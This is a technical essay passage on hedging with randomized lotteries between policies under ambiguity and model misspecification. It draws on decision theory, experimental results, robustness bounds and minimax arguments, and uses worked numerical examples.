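Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown ratio. A bet pays 1 if the drawn ball has the chosen color. Many people don't mind which color they bet on but prefer the known urn for either color. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) reports that many laboratory studies have confirmed this pattern. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn can justify preferring the known urn for both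 colors. If red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, black has more, so the unknown urn is better for a bet on black.

Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that such a person could toss a fair coin and bet on red after heads and on black after tails. This bet wins half the time whichever color is drawn. The coin therefore makes the unknown urn a fair bet, so there is no reason to pay extra for the known one.

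Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, published in 1989, gives Ellsberg's preference a formula. A person who follows it has a set C of probability distributions over the possible states of the world, and values a bet f at

U(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) × u(f(s)),

where u(f(s)) is the utility of what the bet pays in state s. This is the same calculation as W(π), with distributions in place of world models. If C allows every composition of the unknown urn, a bet on either color from it is worth 0, while a bet on the known urn is worth 1/2.

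Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. Under their uncertainty aversion axiom, a person who is indifferent between f and g considers any mixture of the two at least as good as f. Under another axiom, mixing each of two options with the same constant payment never reverses their ranking. This fits the earlier finding that a policy with the same value in every model provides no hedge.

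In these axioms, a "mixture" blends payoffs state by state, so an even mixture of the red and black bets gives an even chance of winning whether the ball is red or black. Tossing a coin after the draw would produce this, but Raiffa tosses the coin before the draw. The theory treats the two procedures as equal because it assumes that the order of the toss and the draw makes no difference, an assumption it takes from a 1963 paper by Anscombe and Aumann. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed extensions of decision problems under uncertainty*, state a related condition for lotteries over actions: the decision maker is indifferent between actions that give the same distribution of consequences in every state.

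The proof that the lottery succeeds with probability 0.65 in both models doesn't use this assumption. Concluding that the lottery is therefore as good as a single policy with the same success probabilities does require it.

### When the coin comes first

In *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Saito (2011) objects to that conclusion. After the coin lands heads, the person holds a bet on red from an urn of unknown composition, which is what they wanted to avoid. Tossing a coin before the state of the world is settled smooths the expected payoff calculated before the toss, but not what the person faces afterward.

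Saito replaces the assumption about order with a weaker one, the indifference axiom, which uses two ways of comparing lotteries. Suppose one coin chooses the color to bet on, and another pays 1 after heads and nothing after tails. Both give an even chance of winning whichever color is drawn, so they match when compared state by state. They differ when compared by what the person holds after the toss, which is a bet with unknown odds in the first case and a known payment in the second. The axiom requires indifference only between lotteries that match in both comparisons.

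Together with versions of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, this leads to the formula

δ × (worst case of the average) + (1 − δ) × (average of the worst cases).

For the lottery between A and B, the two sides of the inequality for mixtures are 0.65 and 0.45, and the formula combines them as 0.65δ + 0.45(1 − δ). Raiffa's position corresponds to δ = 1. At δ = 0, tossing a coin beforehand has no hedging value. In the 2014 paper, Saito interprets δ as the strength of a person's belief that the coin removes the effects of uncertainty, and regards both extremes as legitimate. Here, someone whose δ is above 0.25 would choose the even lottery, and someone whose δ is below 0.25 would run A and keep its guarantee of 0.5.

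Part of the dispute depends on whether the coin is independent of the world. Klibanoff (2001), in *Stochastically Independent Randomization and Uncertainty Aversion*, shows that some arguments against a preference for randomization rely on preferences that don't treat the coin as independent. Klibanoff also imposes independence on Choquet expected utility, a rival of the maxmin rule in which the weights on events need not add up like probabilities. Its uncertainty-averse versions then reduce to ordinary expected utility, where hedging has no special value. With independence imposed, the maxmin rule still allows a wide variety of uncertainty-averse preferences.

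If the coin and the world are independent, the worst case for the lottery between A and B is 0.65, whether the toss comes before or after the world is settled. It can fall to 0.45 only if the two are linked. Someone who uses 0.45 before the toss despite independence does so because they prefer not to count a hedge that won't protect them once they know the result, not because 0.65 is wrong.

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, allow for intermediate cases by splitting nature's choice into two steps. Nature chooses a set of probability distributions, called a scenario, before the person moves, and picks one distribution from that set afterward. Suppose that an urn holds 100 red and black balls, of which either 60 to 80 or 20 to 40 are red. Nature chooses the range before the toss and the exact number afterward.

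A bet on either color alone guarantees only a 0.2 chance of winning. Suppose a coin chooses the color and the urn is mostly red. In the worst case, nature puts in 60 red balls if the bet is on red and 80 if it is on black, so the chances of winning are 0.6 and 0.2, an average of 0.4. A mostly black urn gives the same average. The coin removes part of the uncertainty, since the guarantee would be 0.5 if nature had settled everything before the toss and 0.2 if it had settled nothing.

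Much of the uncertainty about verified policies concerns facts that are already settled. Whether nesting boxes help the Gouldian finch is largely a fact about the bird, even if none of the four experts knows it, whereas next season's rainfall is still open. On this view, a lottery between management plans hedges the experts' disagreement about the finch better than it hedges the weather. In *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) develop a theory in which the coin is always flipped first and the coin bet is exactly as ambiguous as a plain bet on one color. They consider both orders equally plausible in general and leave the choice to the application, but add that in many decision problems it is unclear which order is correct.

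### A laboratory test of the coin

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested Raiffa's argument on students in Santa Barbara, California. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 balls that were green or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each student placed one bet on white, green, yellow, or whichever of green and yellow a coin flip would select. A correct bet paid 10 dollars. A bet on white wins with probability 0.49 and the coin-flip bet with probability 0.5, so nobody who accepts Raiffa's argument should choose white.

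Some students first watched short videos. One video explained that following the coin wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. The other explained that, once the coin has landed, nobody can state the chance of winning, which is close to Saito's point.

| Videos watched | Students | White | Green or yellow | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| For the coin | 48 | 29% | 4% | 67% |
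| Against the coin | 44 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Both | 56 | 23% | 21% | 55% |

Few students saw the coin as a hedge without help, but most chose it after hearing both sides. In a parallel version, the experimenters did not offer the coin, and the videos suggested imagining a toss instead. In that version, 45% of students chose White without videos and 58% chose it after both. With both videos, the difference between 58% and 23% is statistically clear, although the researchers thought of that comparison only after seeing the data. They think some people want a hedge but can't create one and stick to it on their own.

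In this experiment the coin toss came after the draw from the boxes, so Saito's objection about order did not apply. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) varied the order in *Randomize at your own Risk*. Their subjects could bet on a bag with one red and one blue chip, which paid 10 euros, or on a bag with two chips of unknown color, which paid 10.20 euros. When subjects picked a color and made one choice, 50% chose the known bag. Other subjects made a choice for each color, and a die roll determined which choice counted. The share who chose the known bag both times was 28.7% when the die roll came before the draw of the chips and 25.3% when it came after, and the difference is not significant.

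The die works like Raiffa's coin, because someone who picks the unknown bag for both colors has an even chance of winning no matter what the bag contains. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects seem to have used the die that way, and they did so in either order. People's choices can't show which figure is right, but the objection that the coin comes too early doesn't seem to have influenced these subjects much.

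### Why someone might want to toss again

Suppose there is also a policy D that succeeds with probability 0.55 in both models. Before the toss, someone who ranks options by their worst case prefers the lottery to D, because the lottery guarantees a success probability of 0.65 and D only 0.55. After the toss, they prefer D whatever the result, because A guarantees only 0.5 and B only 0.4.

Preferences that reverse like this violate dynamic consistency. As used in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002), dynamic consistency requires that if two plans are the same up to now, and one is at least as good as the other in every situation that could arise next, it is also at least as good now. D is better than the lottery in both situations that could arise next, but worse now.

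A person who acts on each preference as it arises turns down D, tosses the coin, then switches to D, and succeeds with probability 0.55 in both models. Sticking to the draw would have given a probability of 0.65 in both.

If D isn't available, the person will want to toss again, since a new lottery guarantees 0.65. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that this could go on forever. Redrawing before the run starts does no harm if the decision to redraw doesn't depend on the result, but in practice that decision probably would depend on it. An operator who accepts A but tosses once more after B runs A with probability 0.75, which lowers the guarantee to 0.575. An operator who keeps tossing until A comes up has in effect chosen A, with its guarantee of 0.5.

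One remedy is to make the draw binding. Bade (2016) finds that people who follow through on every plan that was best at the outset can't be told apart from Bayesians, who use a single probability for each event. In the example, a Bayesian who gives model 1 a probability of 0.375 expects A to succeed with probability 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.65, the same as B. This person wouldn't want to redraw after either result and would never switch to D. Someone who holds the lottery for its worst case and then honors the result behaves the same way, without having to believe that model 1 has a probability of 0.375.

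Binding oneself also has a drawback in principle. After the coin has selected B, the figure of 0.65 still includes runs of A that can no longer happen, and it isn't obvious why they should count. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) note in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* that people who are averse to unknown odds generally have to give up either dynamic consistency or the principle of ignoring what can no longer happen. Most of the subjects in their experiment who were averse to unknown odds violated at least one of the two.

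### Lowering the figure in advance

Epstein and Schneider avoid the conflict by changing the earlier valuation instead of the later one. In their model, a person updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and works backward from the end, taking the worst case at each step. The result agrees with a single worst case taken at the start if the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of beliefs about the next piece of news with beliefs about what follows. This sense of "rectangular" is close to the one used for model sets.

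For the lottery, the next piece of information is the result of the toss. In the original set, each distribution gives model 1 the same probability after heads as after tails. The smallest rectangular set that contains it also includes a distribution in which model 2 is certain after the coin selects A and model 1 is certain after it selects B. Working backward therefore gives the averaged bound of 0.45. D now beats the lottery both before and after the toss, so the person never has a reason to change their mind. But the whole gain from mixing is lost, just as it would be if the worst-case model were chosen after the draw.

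Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, reach a matching general conclusion, that dynamically consistent people are indifferent to randomizing beforehand.

Epstein and Schneider use an urn like Iyengar's, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, to show that enlarging the set can also overturn a sensible ranking. A person thinks that between 15 and 45 balls are blue. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, while "red or green" guarantees a probability of only 1/2. If the person then learns that the drawn ball isn't green, a bet on red guarantees 0.4 and a bet on blue only 1/3, so the ranking reverses. Enlarging the set to the smallest rectangular one makes the person consistent, but it lowers the initial guarantee for "blue or green" to 4/9 and leaves "red or green" at 1/2. The person therefore prefers "red or green" from the start,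 even though exactly 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green.

They accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such cases, though they consider it natural in many others. They also distinguish the distributions a person thinks possible from the larger set the person uses to value plans, so someone could use 0.45 for planning without believing that a coin can influence the weather.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which the person learns things. If they learn which model is true before learning how the coin landed, the original set is already rectangular and the lottery's guarantee stays at 0.65. The same holds for someone who learns whether the run succeeded but never learns which policy ran.

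### Matching the figure to the decision

A regulator who must approve the lottery in advance and can't intervene later has good reason to use 0.65. Choosing D instead would lower the probability of success by 0.10 in both models. The 0.65 figure also suits an operator who holds a new lottery for each of many runs in the same unknown world, because about 65% of those runs will succeed whichever model is true.

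Someone who learns the result of the toss and can still cancel the run or arrange a rescue team should use the guarantee of the policy that is about to run. If they have to pay for the rescue team before the toss, and it must be adequate for either policy, they should plan for 0.4. An operator who expects to replace the drawn policy with D should count on 0.55 from the start, because D will run.

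Saito raises a related point about Ellsberg's questions, in which the experimenter has already fixed the color and the subject can choose only the urn. Raiffa's coin does not help such a subject. A customer who receives a system after its maker has drawn the policy is in the same position. The maker can truthfully advertise a guarantee of 0.65 for the procedure, but a customer who knows that the system runs B has a guarantee of only 0.4.

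### Two parties and one draw

Now suppose two groups rely on the guarantee. One wants to protect the finch and the other a rare wallaby, and each has its own specification for the coming season. Plan A guarantees the finch group's specification with probability 0.9 and the wallaby group's with probability 0.3. Plan B does the reverse. An even lottery between the plans guarantees each group at least 0.6 before the draw, but after it one group has a guarantee of 0.9 and the other has 0.3.

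Unlike the drop in the single-person example, the losing group's drop is just bad luck in the toss. The 0.6 is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, so it includes no gain from mixing. Saito's formula gives at least 0.6 for any δ between 0 and 1, and working backward as Epstein and Schneider do also gives 0.6. If a group's two guarantees have different worst models, its true figure before the toss is higher than 0.6, but the extra is open to all the objections above, so a cautious negotiator wouldn't give up much for it.

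With one person, the lottery was more attractive than either result, so that person would want to redraw whatever the outcome, and nobody would defend the draw. Here only the loser wants another toss, which would raise its guarantee from 0.3 to 0.6. The winner would refuse because its guarantee would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. This refusal helps keep the agreement in place if the winner can enforce it.

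Fairness raises the same issue of timing as hedging. Saito observes in *Preference for randomization* that a lottery held beforehand can give people equal prospects but not equal results. Suppose that a third plan guarantees each group 0.5. Before the toss, the lottery guarantees each group more than that. After the toss, it guarantees the worse-off group only 0.3, so someone who cares most about that group's position then would choose the third plan.

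If the same dispute returns every season, the groups can use plan A one year and plan B the next instead of flipping a coin. This guarantees each group an average of 0.6 over the two years, provided the component bounds hold from whatever state the previous season leaves behind.

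## When the true world lies outside the verified models

The guarantees so far cover only the models in a set. If the true world isn't in the set, which statisticians call misspecification, the proofs don't directly apply to it. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues argue in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2025) that this is the normal situation, because every model is a simplification.

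Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover every effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of what could happen. They also describe how a sound assessment can go out of date. A self-driving car may pass a million miles of tests, but if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the test conditions will no longer match those on the road.

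### How much of the averaged bound survives

Let T be the true world, L_i the component bound of policy π_i, and d_i the most by which π_i can fall short of that bound in T. The mixture's value in T is the weighted average of its components' values, so

Σ λ_i V(π_i, T) ≥ Σ λ_i L_i − Σ λ_i d_i.

The averaged bound therefore falls by at most the average of the shortfalls. In the running example, policy A has a bound of 0.5 and policy B a bound of 0.4. If A can fall short of its bound by up to 0.02 and B by up to 0.30, an even lottery between them succeeds with probability at least 0.45 − 0.16 = 0.29.

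A success probability can't be negative, so a component's true success probability can fall below its verified bound by at most the bound itself. If a lottery draws B one time in ten, errors about B can lower the lottery's success probability by at most 0.04 below its guarantee, even if B always fails in the true world.

T doesn't have to be a Markov decision process, and its response to an action may depend on the whole past. As before, the only requirement is that this response is the same whichever policy the lottery drew.

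### Errors that add up over a run

The formula is useful only if we can quantify d_i. One way is to start from the accuracy of the transition probabilities.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. For example, if a model assigns three next states the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the true probabilities are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, the distance is (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02)/2 = 0.05.

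Suppose the set contains a model M whose transition probabilities are within ε, in total variation, of those of the true world T at every step. Then the probability of any event over H steps differs between M and T by at most Hε.

The proof uses the overlap of two distributions, which we get by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and adding these up. The overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance, so it is at least 1 − ε for a single step. The probability of a run is a policy factor times a transition probability for each step, and the policy factor is the same in M and T. The smaller of two products is at least the product of the smaller factors, so each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap. After H steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^H. The probability of any event therefore differs by at most

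1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this argument for the distribution of states. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the same bound for whole sequences of observations and shows that it can't be improved in general. An extreme case is a machine that never breaks down in the model but in reality breaks down with probability ε at each step.

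For H = 100 and ε = 0.0005, the simple bound is 0.05 and the finer one is 0.049. We can therefore set d_i = 0.05 for every component, which lowers the averaged bound for A and B from 0.45 to 0.40.

An error of 0.0005 is very small, though. The table shows how much data it takes to estimate a single probability this accurately, using Hoeffding's inequality as before. It covers the case of two possible next states, where the total variation distance is just the error in one probability.

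| Trials | 95% margin of error | Largest change over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.13 |
| 7,400,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

With 10,000 trials, the bound is too weak to be useful here because 0.75 exceeds both component bounds. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) likewise warns that the bound quickly approaches 1 as the horizon grows, which makes it unsuitable for long runs.

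Discounting limits the damage, because late steps count for less. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy's discounted value differs between M and T by at most

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

This is Lobel and Parr's result for models with correct rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, it gives 66 out of a possible 100. The standard older formula, γε/(1 − γ)², gives 198, more than the largest possible value, because it keeps adding new errors after the overlap has run out. Lobel and Parr's bound is exact for some pairs of models, so a better proof can't lower it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from changing what the model is trained to get right.

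The true world must be within ε of the same model in the set throughout the run. In the two-room example, the state hull contained a world that took each of its rows from one of the two candidates. Checking the rows one at a time would find no error, yet both policies always failed in that world. If the true world might combine the candidates in this way, the component proofs have to cover the rectangular hull.

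### Why the mixing gain is more fragile

The bound on errors applies to every policy, including a mixture. An even lottery between A and B succeeds with probability 0.65 in both model 1 and model 2, so in a true world within 0.0005 of either model it succeeds with probability at least 0.60 over 100 steps. Small errors therefore lower the guarantee only slightly, and most of the gain from mixing remains.

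Losses can be much larger when the true world is unlike either model. Suppose the engineer overlooked a third model, in which A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst case without model 3 | Worst case with model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Even mixture | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

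Both component bounds stay the same, but the mixture's worst case drops from 0.65 to 0.45, which eliminates the whole gain. A verifier that repeated the two component proofs with model 3 included would get 0.5 and 0.4 again and would not detect the drop.

In terms of slack, the amount by which a policy exceeds its own worst case, the gain was the smallest average slack in any model. If a new model leaves the components' worst cases alone, the new gain is the smaller of the old gain and the average slack in the new model. In model 3, neither policy has any slack. (A new model can also lower the components' own worst cases, so the effect of a larger set on the gain in a real problem is something to measure.)

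The averaged bound holds in every world where each component meets its own bound, even if nobody thought of that world. The figure of 0.65 also requires that no possible world is bad for both A and B, which is hard to support with a short list of models. In the finch example, a new disease that none of the experts modelled could make both plans do badly, even though a lottery between them may look like a good hedge because the experts disagree about which works best.

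The overlooked world can be similar to the others. For B's success probability to fall from 0.8 in model 2 to 0.4 in model 3 over 100 steps, the transition probabilities must differ by at least 0.0051 at some step. The same minimum applies to A's fall from 0.9 in model 1. Since 10,000 trials leave a margin of error of 0.014, that much data may not rule out such a world.

### Components verified on different sets

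Different teams often verify their policies against different sets of models. One team may have used last year's version of a simulator, or consulted other experts. The averaged bound for a mixture of two such policies then holds only for the models in both sets.

Suppose policy E has a proven bound of 0.9 on models 1 and 2, and policy F has a proven bound of 0.8 on models 2 and 3. These policies and models are unrelated to those in the last table. Nothing is known about E in model 3 or F in model 1, so the only safe assumption is that each policy always fails there.

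| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven for E | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Proven for F | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Even mixture | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The average of the two bounds, 0.85, is correct for model 2. The proofs support only 0.45 for model 1 and 0.40 for model 3, so the even lottery guarantees 0.40 over all three models. The best choice of weights draws E with probability 0.47 and raises the guarantee only to 0.42.

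Still, 0.40 is more than either policy alone guarantees over the three models, since E might always fail in model 3 and F in model 1. If the teams can't agree on whose models to believe, the lottery partly protects them against choosing the wrong list.

The problem is more serious with strong guarantees. Suppose a lottery draws one of ten policies with equal probability, and each is proven to fail with probability at most 0.01. If one of the ten proofs doesn't cover some model, the lottery's failure probability in that model could be as high as 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109, about eleven times the limit.

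A loose bound can restore most of the lost guarantee. If someone proves that F succeeds with probability at least 0.6 in model 1, the mixture's guarantee there rises from 0.45 to 0.75. Without such a proof, an unverified policy's probability of satisfying a specification is still at least zero. But if policies are judged by a reward that can be negative, the mixture has no guarantee outside the overlap until someone finds a lower bound on the unverified policy's reward.

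### One confidence level or several

A worst-case value over a set estimated from data is only as reliable as the claim that the set contains the truth. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that if a set contains the truth with 95% confidence, its worst-case values are valid bounds for all possible decisions at once, also with 95% confidence. Every bound is valid if the set contains the truth, but any of them may fail if it doesn't.

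A single 95% set works for every mixture of any number of policies, even one whose components and weights the operator chose after seeing the data. It also supports the mixing gain, because a mixture is itself a policy with a worst case over the same set.

If two sets are built separately and each has a 5% chance of excluding the true model, the chance that at least one excludes it can be as high as 10%. The averaged bound therefore has a confidence of only 90%, or 90.25% (0.95²) if the sets come from independent data. The intersection of the two sets is also a 90% confidence set.

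The operator can restore 95% overall by building each of the two sets at 97.5%, or at 99.5% if there are ten sets. The higher levels increase the margin of error only modestly. With 100 trials, Hoeffding's margin of error for one probability is 0.136 at 95%, 0.148 at 97.5% and 0.173 at 99.5%.

A weaker statement also holds without correction. With at least 95% confidence, at least one of the two sets contains the truth, so at least one component meets its bound. If the lottery chooses A and B with equal probability, it then succeeds with probability at least 0.20, half of B's bound.

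### Policies tested one at a time

An operator may skip the model set and test each policy directly. Running a policy 100 times in the real environment and counting the successes gives a lower confidence bound on its true success probability. This avoids misspecification if the environment doesn't change between testing and deployment, but it introduces a selection problem.

Suppose the operator tests 20 policies independently, each with a bound that is too high in 5% of cases, and then picks the policy with the highest bound. If all 20 policies are equally good, the highest bound is too high whenever any of the 20 is. This happens with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, rather than the 5% the operator expects, because picking the highest bound favors policies that were lucky in their tests.

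Kuhn and colleagues list several names for this effect, including overfitting and the optimizer's curse. Randomizing among the selected policies doesn't remove it, because if each policy's bound is too high, the mixture's bound is too.

One remedy is to test the selected policies again on new runs and use only the new results. Another is to correct for all 20 policies, including the 18 or so that the operator rejected. Each bound then needs a confidence of 99.75%, which raises the one-sided margin of error for 100 runs from 0.12 to 0.17. Choosing the lottery's weights requires no further correction, because if the component bounds all hold at once, the averaged bound holds for every possible choice of weights.

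A shared model set avoids the selection problem because its 95% confidence level doesn't depend on how many policies anyone considers. But the set may have to be very large. Kuhn and colleagues describe a popular kind, the Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions within a certain distance of the observed data. The distance reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With ten uncertain quantities, halving the ball's radius requires about 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data. A large set produces low bounds, so separate tests may be better when there are only a few policies.

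### Replacing the boundary by a penalty

A model set has a sharp edge. A model just inside it counts fully, while one just outside doesn't count at all, which is hard to defend if the set is itself only an approximation. An alternative is to consider every world model, but to give those outside the set a handicap:

W_c(π) = min over all M of [V(π, M) + c(M)].

The penalty c(M) is never negative, and it is zero for models in the set. The worst case is now the minimum, over all models M, of the policy's value under M plus c(M). Less plausible models have higher penalties, so they affect the result less.

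Economists call this form variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006. In *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, Laeven and Stadje (2026) explain how it extends the maxmin rule. The maxmin rule treats all the models in its set as equally plausible, and is the special case where the penalty is infinite outside that set.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues apply the idea to misspecification. They start from a set of "structured" models, each proposed for a reason, such as the climate models available to a policy maker. All other probability distributions are "unstructured" and serve only to test what happens if the proposed models are wrong. The penalty on an unstructured model is its distance from the nearest structured one. A person who applies the maxmin rule only to the structured models may be cautious about which of them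 is right, but behaves as if one of them must be. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that most earlier theories didn't separate uncertainty about which model is right from the worry that none is, although experiments suggest that the difference matters to people.

The inequality for mixtures still holds. In any model M, the mixture's penalized value is Σ λ_i V(π_i, M) + c(M). The weights add up to one, so we can divide the penalty among the components in the same proportions:

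Σ λ_i V(π_i, M) + c(M) = Σ λ_i [V(π_i, M) + c(M)] ≥ Σ λ_i W_c(π_i).

This is true for every M, including the one that is worst for the mixture. Under each model, the score is an affine function of the weights, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The minimum of affine functions is concave, so the mixture's worst-case score is at least the weighted average of the separate policies' worst-case scores. The argument holds for any shape of c.

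The penalty gives a gradual version of the example with the overlooked model 3:

| Penalty on model 3 | Policy A | Policy B | Even mixture | Mixing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 or more | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

A penalized score isn't a guaranteed success probability. With a penalty of 0.10, the mixture scores 0.55, but if model 3 is true it succeeds with probability 0.45. What the score does guarantee is

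V(π, M) ≥ W_c(π) − c(M)

for every model M. A verifier who reports the score together with the penalty has therefore stated how far the guarantee falls as the world moves away from the set. The penalty plays the part of the shortfall d_i, with the same value for every component.

This also suggests a natural size for the penalty. Let ε(M) be the largest per-step error, in total variation, between M and the nearest model in the set, and let the penalty be Hε(M). By the earlier bound, moving from the set to M lowers any success probability by at most this amount, so once the penalty is added, no model outside the set gives a lower value than the nearest model in it. Every policy and mixture therefore keeps exactly the worst-case value it had on the set. The criterion is more cautious than the ordinary worst case only if the penalty is smaller.

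As shown earlier, a policy that has the same value in every model provides no hedge with a hard set, but it can with a penalty. Suppose policy D succeeds with probability 0.55 everywhere, and policy G succeeds with probability 0.6 in the set and 0.3 in an outside model with a penalty of 0.1. Their worst penalized scores are 0.55 and 0.4, which average 0.475. The even lottery scores 0.575 in the set and 0.425 + 0.1 = 0.525 outside it, so its worst score is 0.525 and the gain is 0.05. The lottery gains because it halves G's drop in success probability in the outside model, while the full penalty is still added to its score.

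### Penalties on runs instead of worlds

The proof requires the penalty c(M) to be the same for every component, so it must depend only on the world model. A common choice is a multiple of the relative entropy, though it is easy to apply this to the wrong distributions. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

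Suppose a verifier penalizes changes to the distribution of a policy's runs, using the relative entropy with a multiple of 1. A policy that succeeds with probability v in the reference model then scores

−ln(1 − v + v/e).

In model 1, A succeeds with probability 0.9 and scores 0.84, while B succeeds with probability 0.4 and scores 0.29. Their average score is 0.57. The even mixture succeeds with probability 0.65 but scores only 0.53, so the inequality fails.

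As with expected shortfall, the coin toss is part of the run, so the opponent can make B more likely. In the theory of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, the probabilities are over states of the world that the decision maker can't influence. If those states don't include the lottery's coin toss, the penalty can't depend on which policy the coin selects, and the inequality holds.

### Infra-Bayesian evaluation

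Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision making for agents whose hypotheses don't include an exact description of their environment. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a first working version for simple repeated choices. They argue that an agent can't expect its hypotheses to include the true environment, since the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

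Their agent judges a policy by the lowest value of

s × (expected return under μ) + b

over a set of triples (s, μ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, s is a scale and b is an offset, neither of them negative. With s = 1 and b = c(M), this has the same form as a penalized worst case. The offset has a different purpose, however. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their expected return to b instead of discarding it, so that its later choices agree with its original plan.

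Each triple scores a policy by an affine function of its expected return, so the same proof shows that the inequality for mixtures holds here too. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a simpler case without scales or offsets. Each action has a fixed set of outcome distributions, which the agent has to learn, and an adversary picks one distribution from the set in every round. The lowest expected value over any one such set also satisfies the inequality.

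The averaged bound can fail badly in environments that respond to the policy itself, which also interest infra-Bayesian researchers. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take only an opaque box or also take a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictions are perfect, always taking one box earns 1,000,000 dollars and always taking both earns 1,000, for an average of 500,500.

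Now suppose the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty whenever it expects the agent to toss a coin. With an even lottery between the two policies, the agent then earns nothing when it takes one box and 1,000 dollars when it takes both, or 500 dollars on average. The figure of 1,000,000 dollars for taking one box was correct only for a world where the opaque box is full, but under a lottery the box is always empty.

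## Computing a mixture's worst case, and how much mixing gains in practice

Most of the examples so far mixed two policies and had two or three models, so a small table was enough to find the worst case. The same method works for any finite list of models. A program evaluates each of n policies in each of N models, averages the policies' values in each model using the lottery's weights, and takes the smallest of the N averages.

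This requires little computation. For a fixed memoryless policy and model, the policy's values solve a system of linear equations with one equation per state, so ten policies and 50 models require solving 500 such systems. The list of models doesn't have to be rectangular, because the method never combines parts of different models.

A verifier that checks a policy against a list computes all these values, but may report only the lowest. If it saved the whole table, anyone could later find the exact worst case of any lottery among the policies without a new proof. If some entries are only lower bounds, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the lottery's worst case.

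### Choosing the best weights

Sometimes the parties negotiate the weights. Someone who wants protection against a wrong model would rather choose the weights with the best guarantee. The averaged bound can't be used to find them, because it is linear in the weights and so is always highest when the policy with the best component bound has all the weight. In the running example, that means always running policy A.

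With the full table, the best weights solve a linear program, which is the problem of maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints:

maximize v, subject to Σ_i λ_i V(π_i, M_j) ≥ v for every model M_j, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i λ_i = 1.

Policy A succeeds with probability 0.9 in model 1 and 0.5 in model 2, and policy B with probability 0.4 in model 1 and 0.8 in model 2. If the lottery draws A with probability λ, it succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.5λ in model 1 and 0.8 − 0.3λ in model 2. The first expression rises with λ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal, at λ = 0.5, where both are 0.65. The even odds used throughout are therefore the best for this pair.

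In nature's matching problem, nature picks model 1 with probability q, and the agent, who knows q but not which model was picked, chooses the better policy. A succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.4q and B with probability 0.8 − 0.4q. Nature minimizes the larger of these by setting q = 0.375, where both are again 0.65.

The two answers agree because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. For any finite table,

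max over λ of min over j of Σ_i λ_i V(π_i, M_j) = min over q of max over i of Σ_j q_j V(π_i, M_j).

For any λ and q, the average of the whole table with weights λ_i q_j is at least the lottery's worst case and at most the value of the best policy against q. So the left side of the theorem cannot exceed the right. The two sides are equal by the duality theorem for linear programs.

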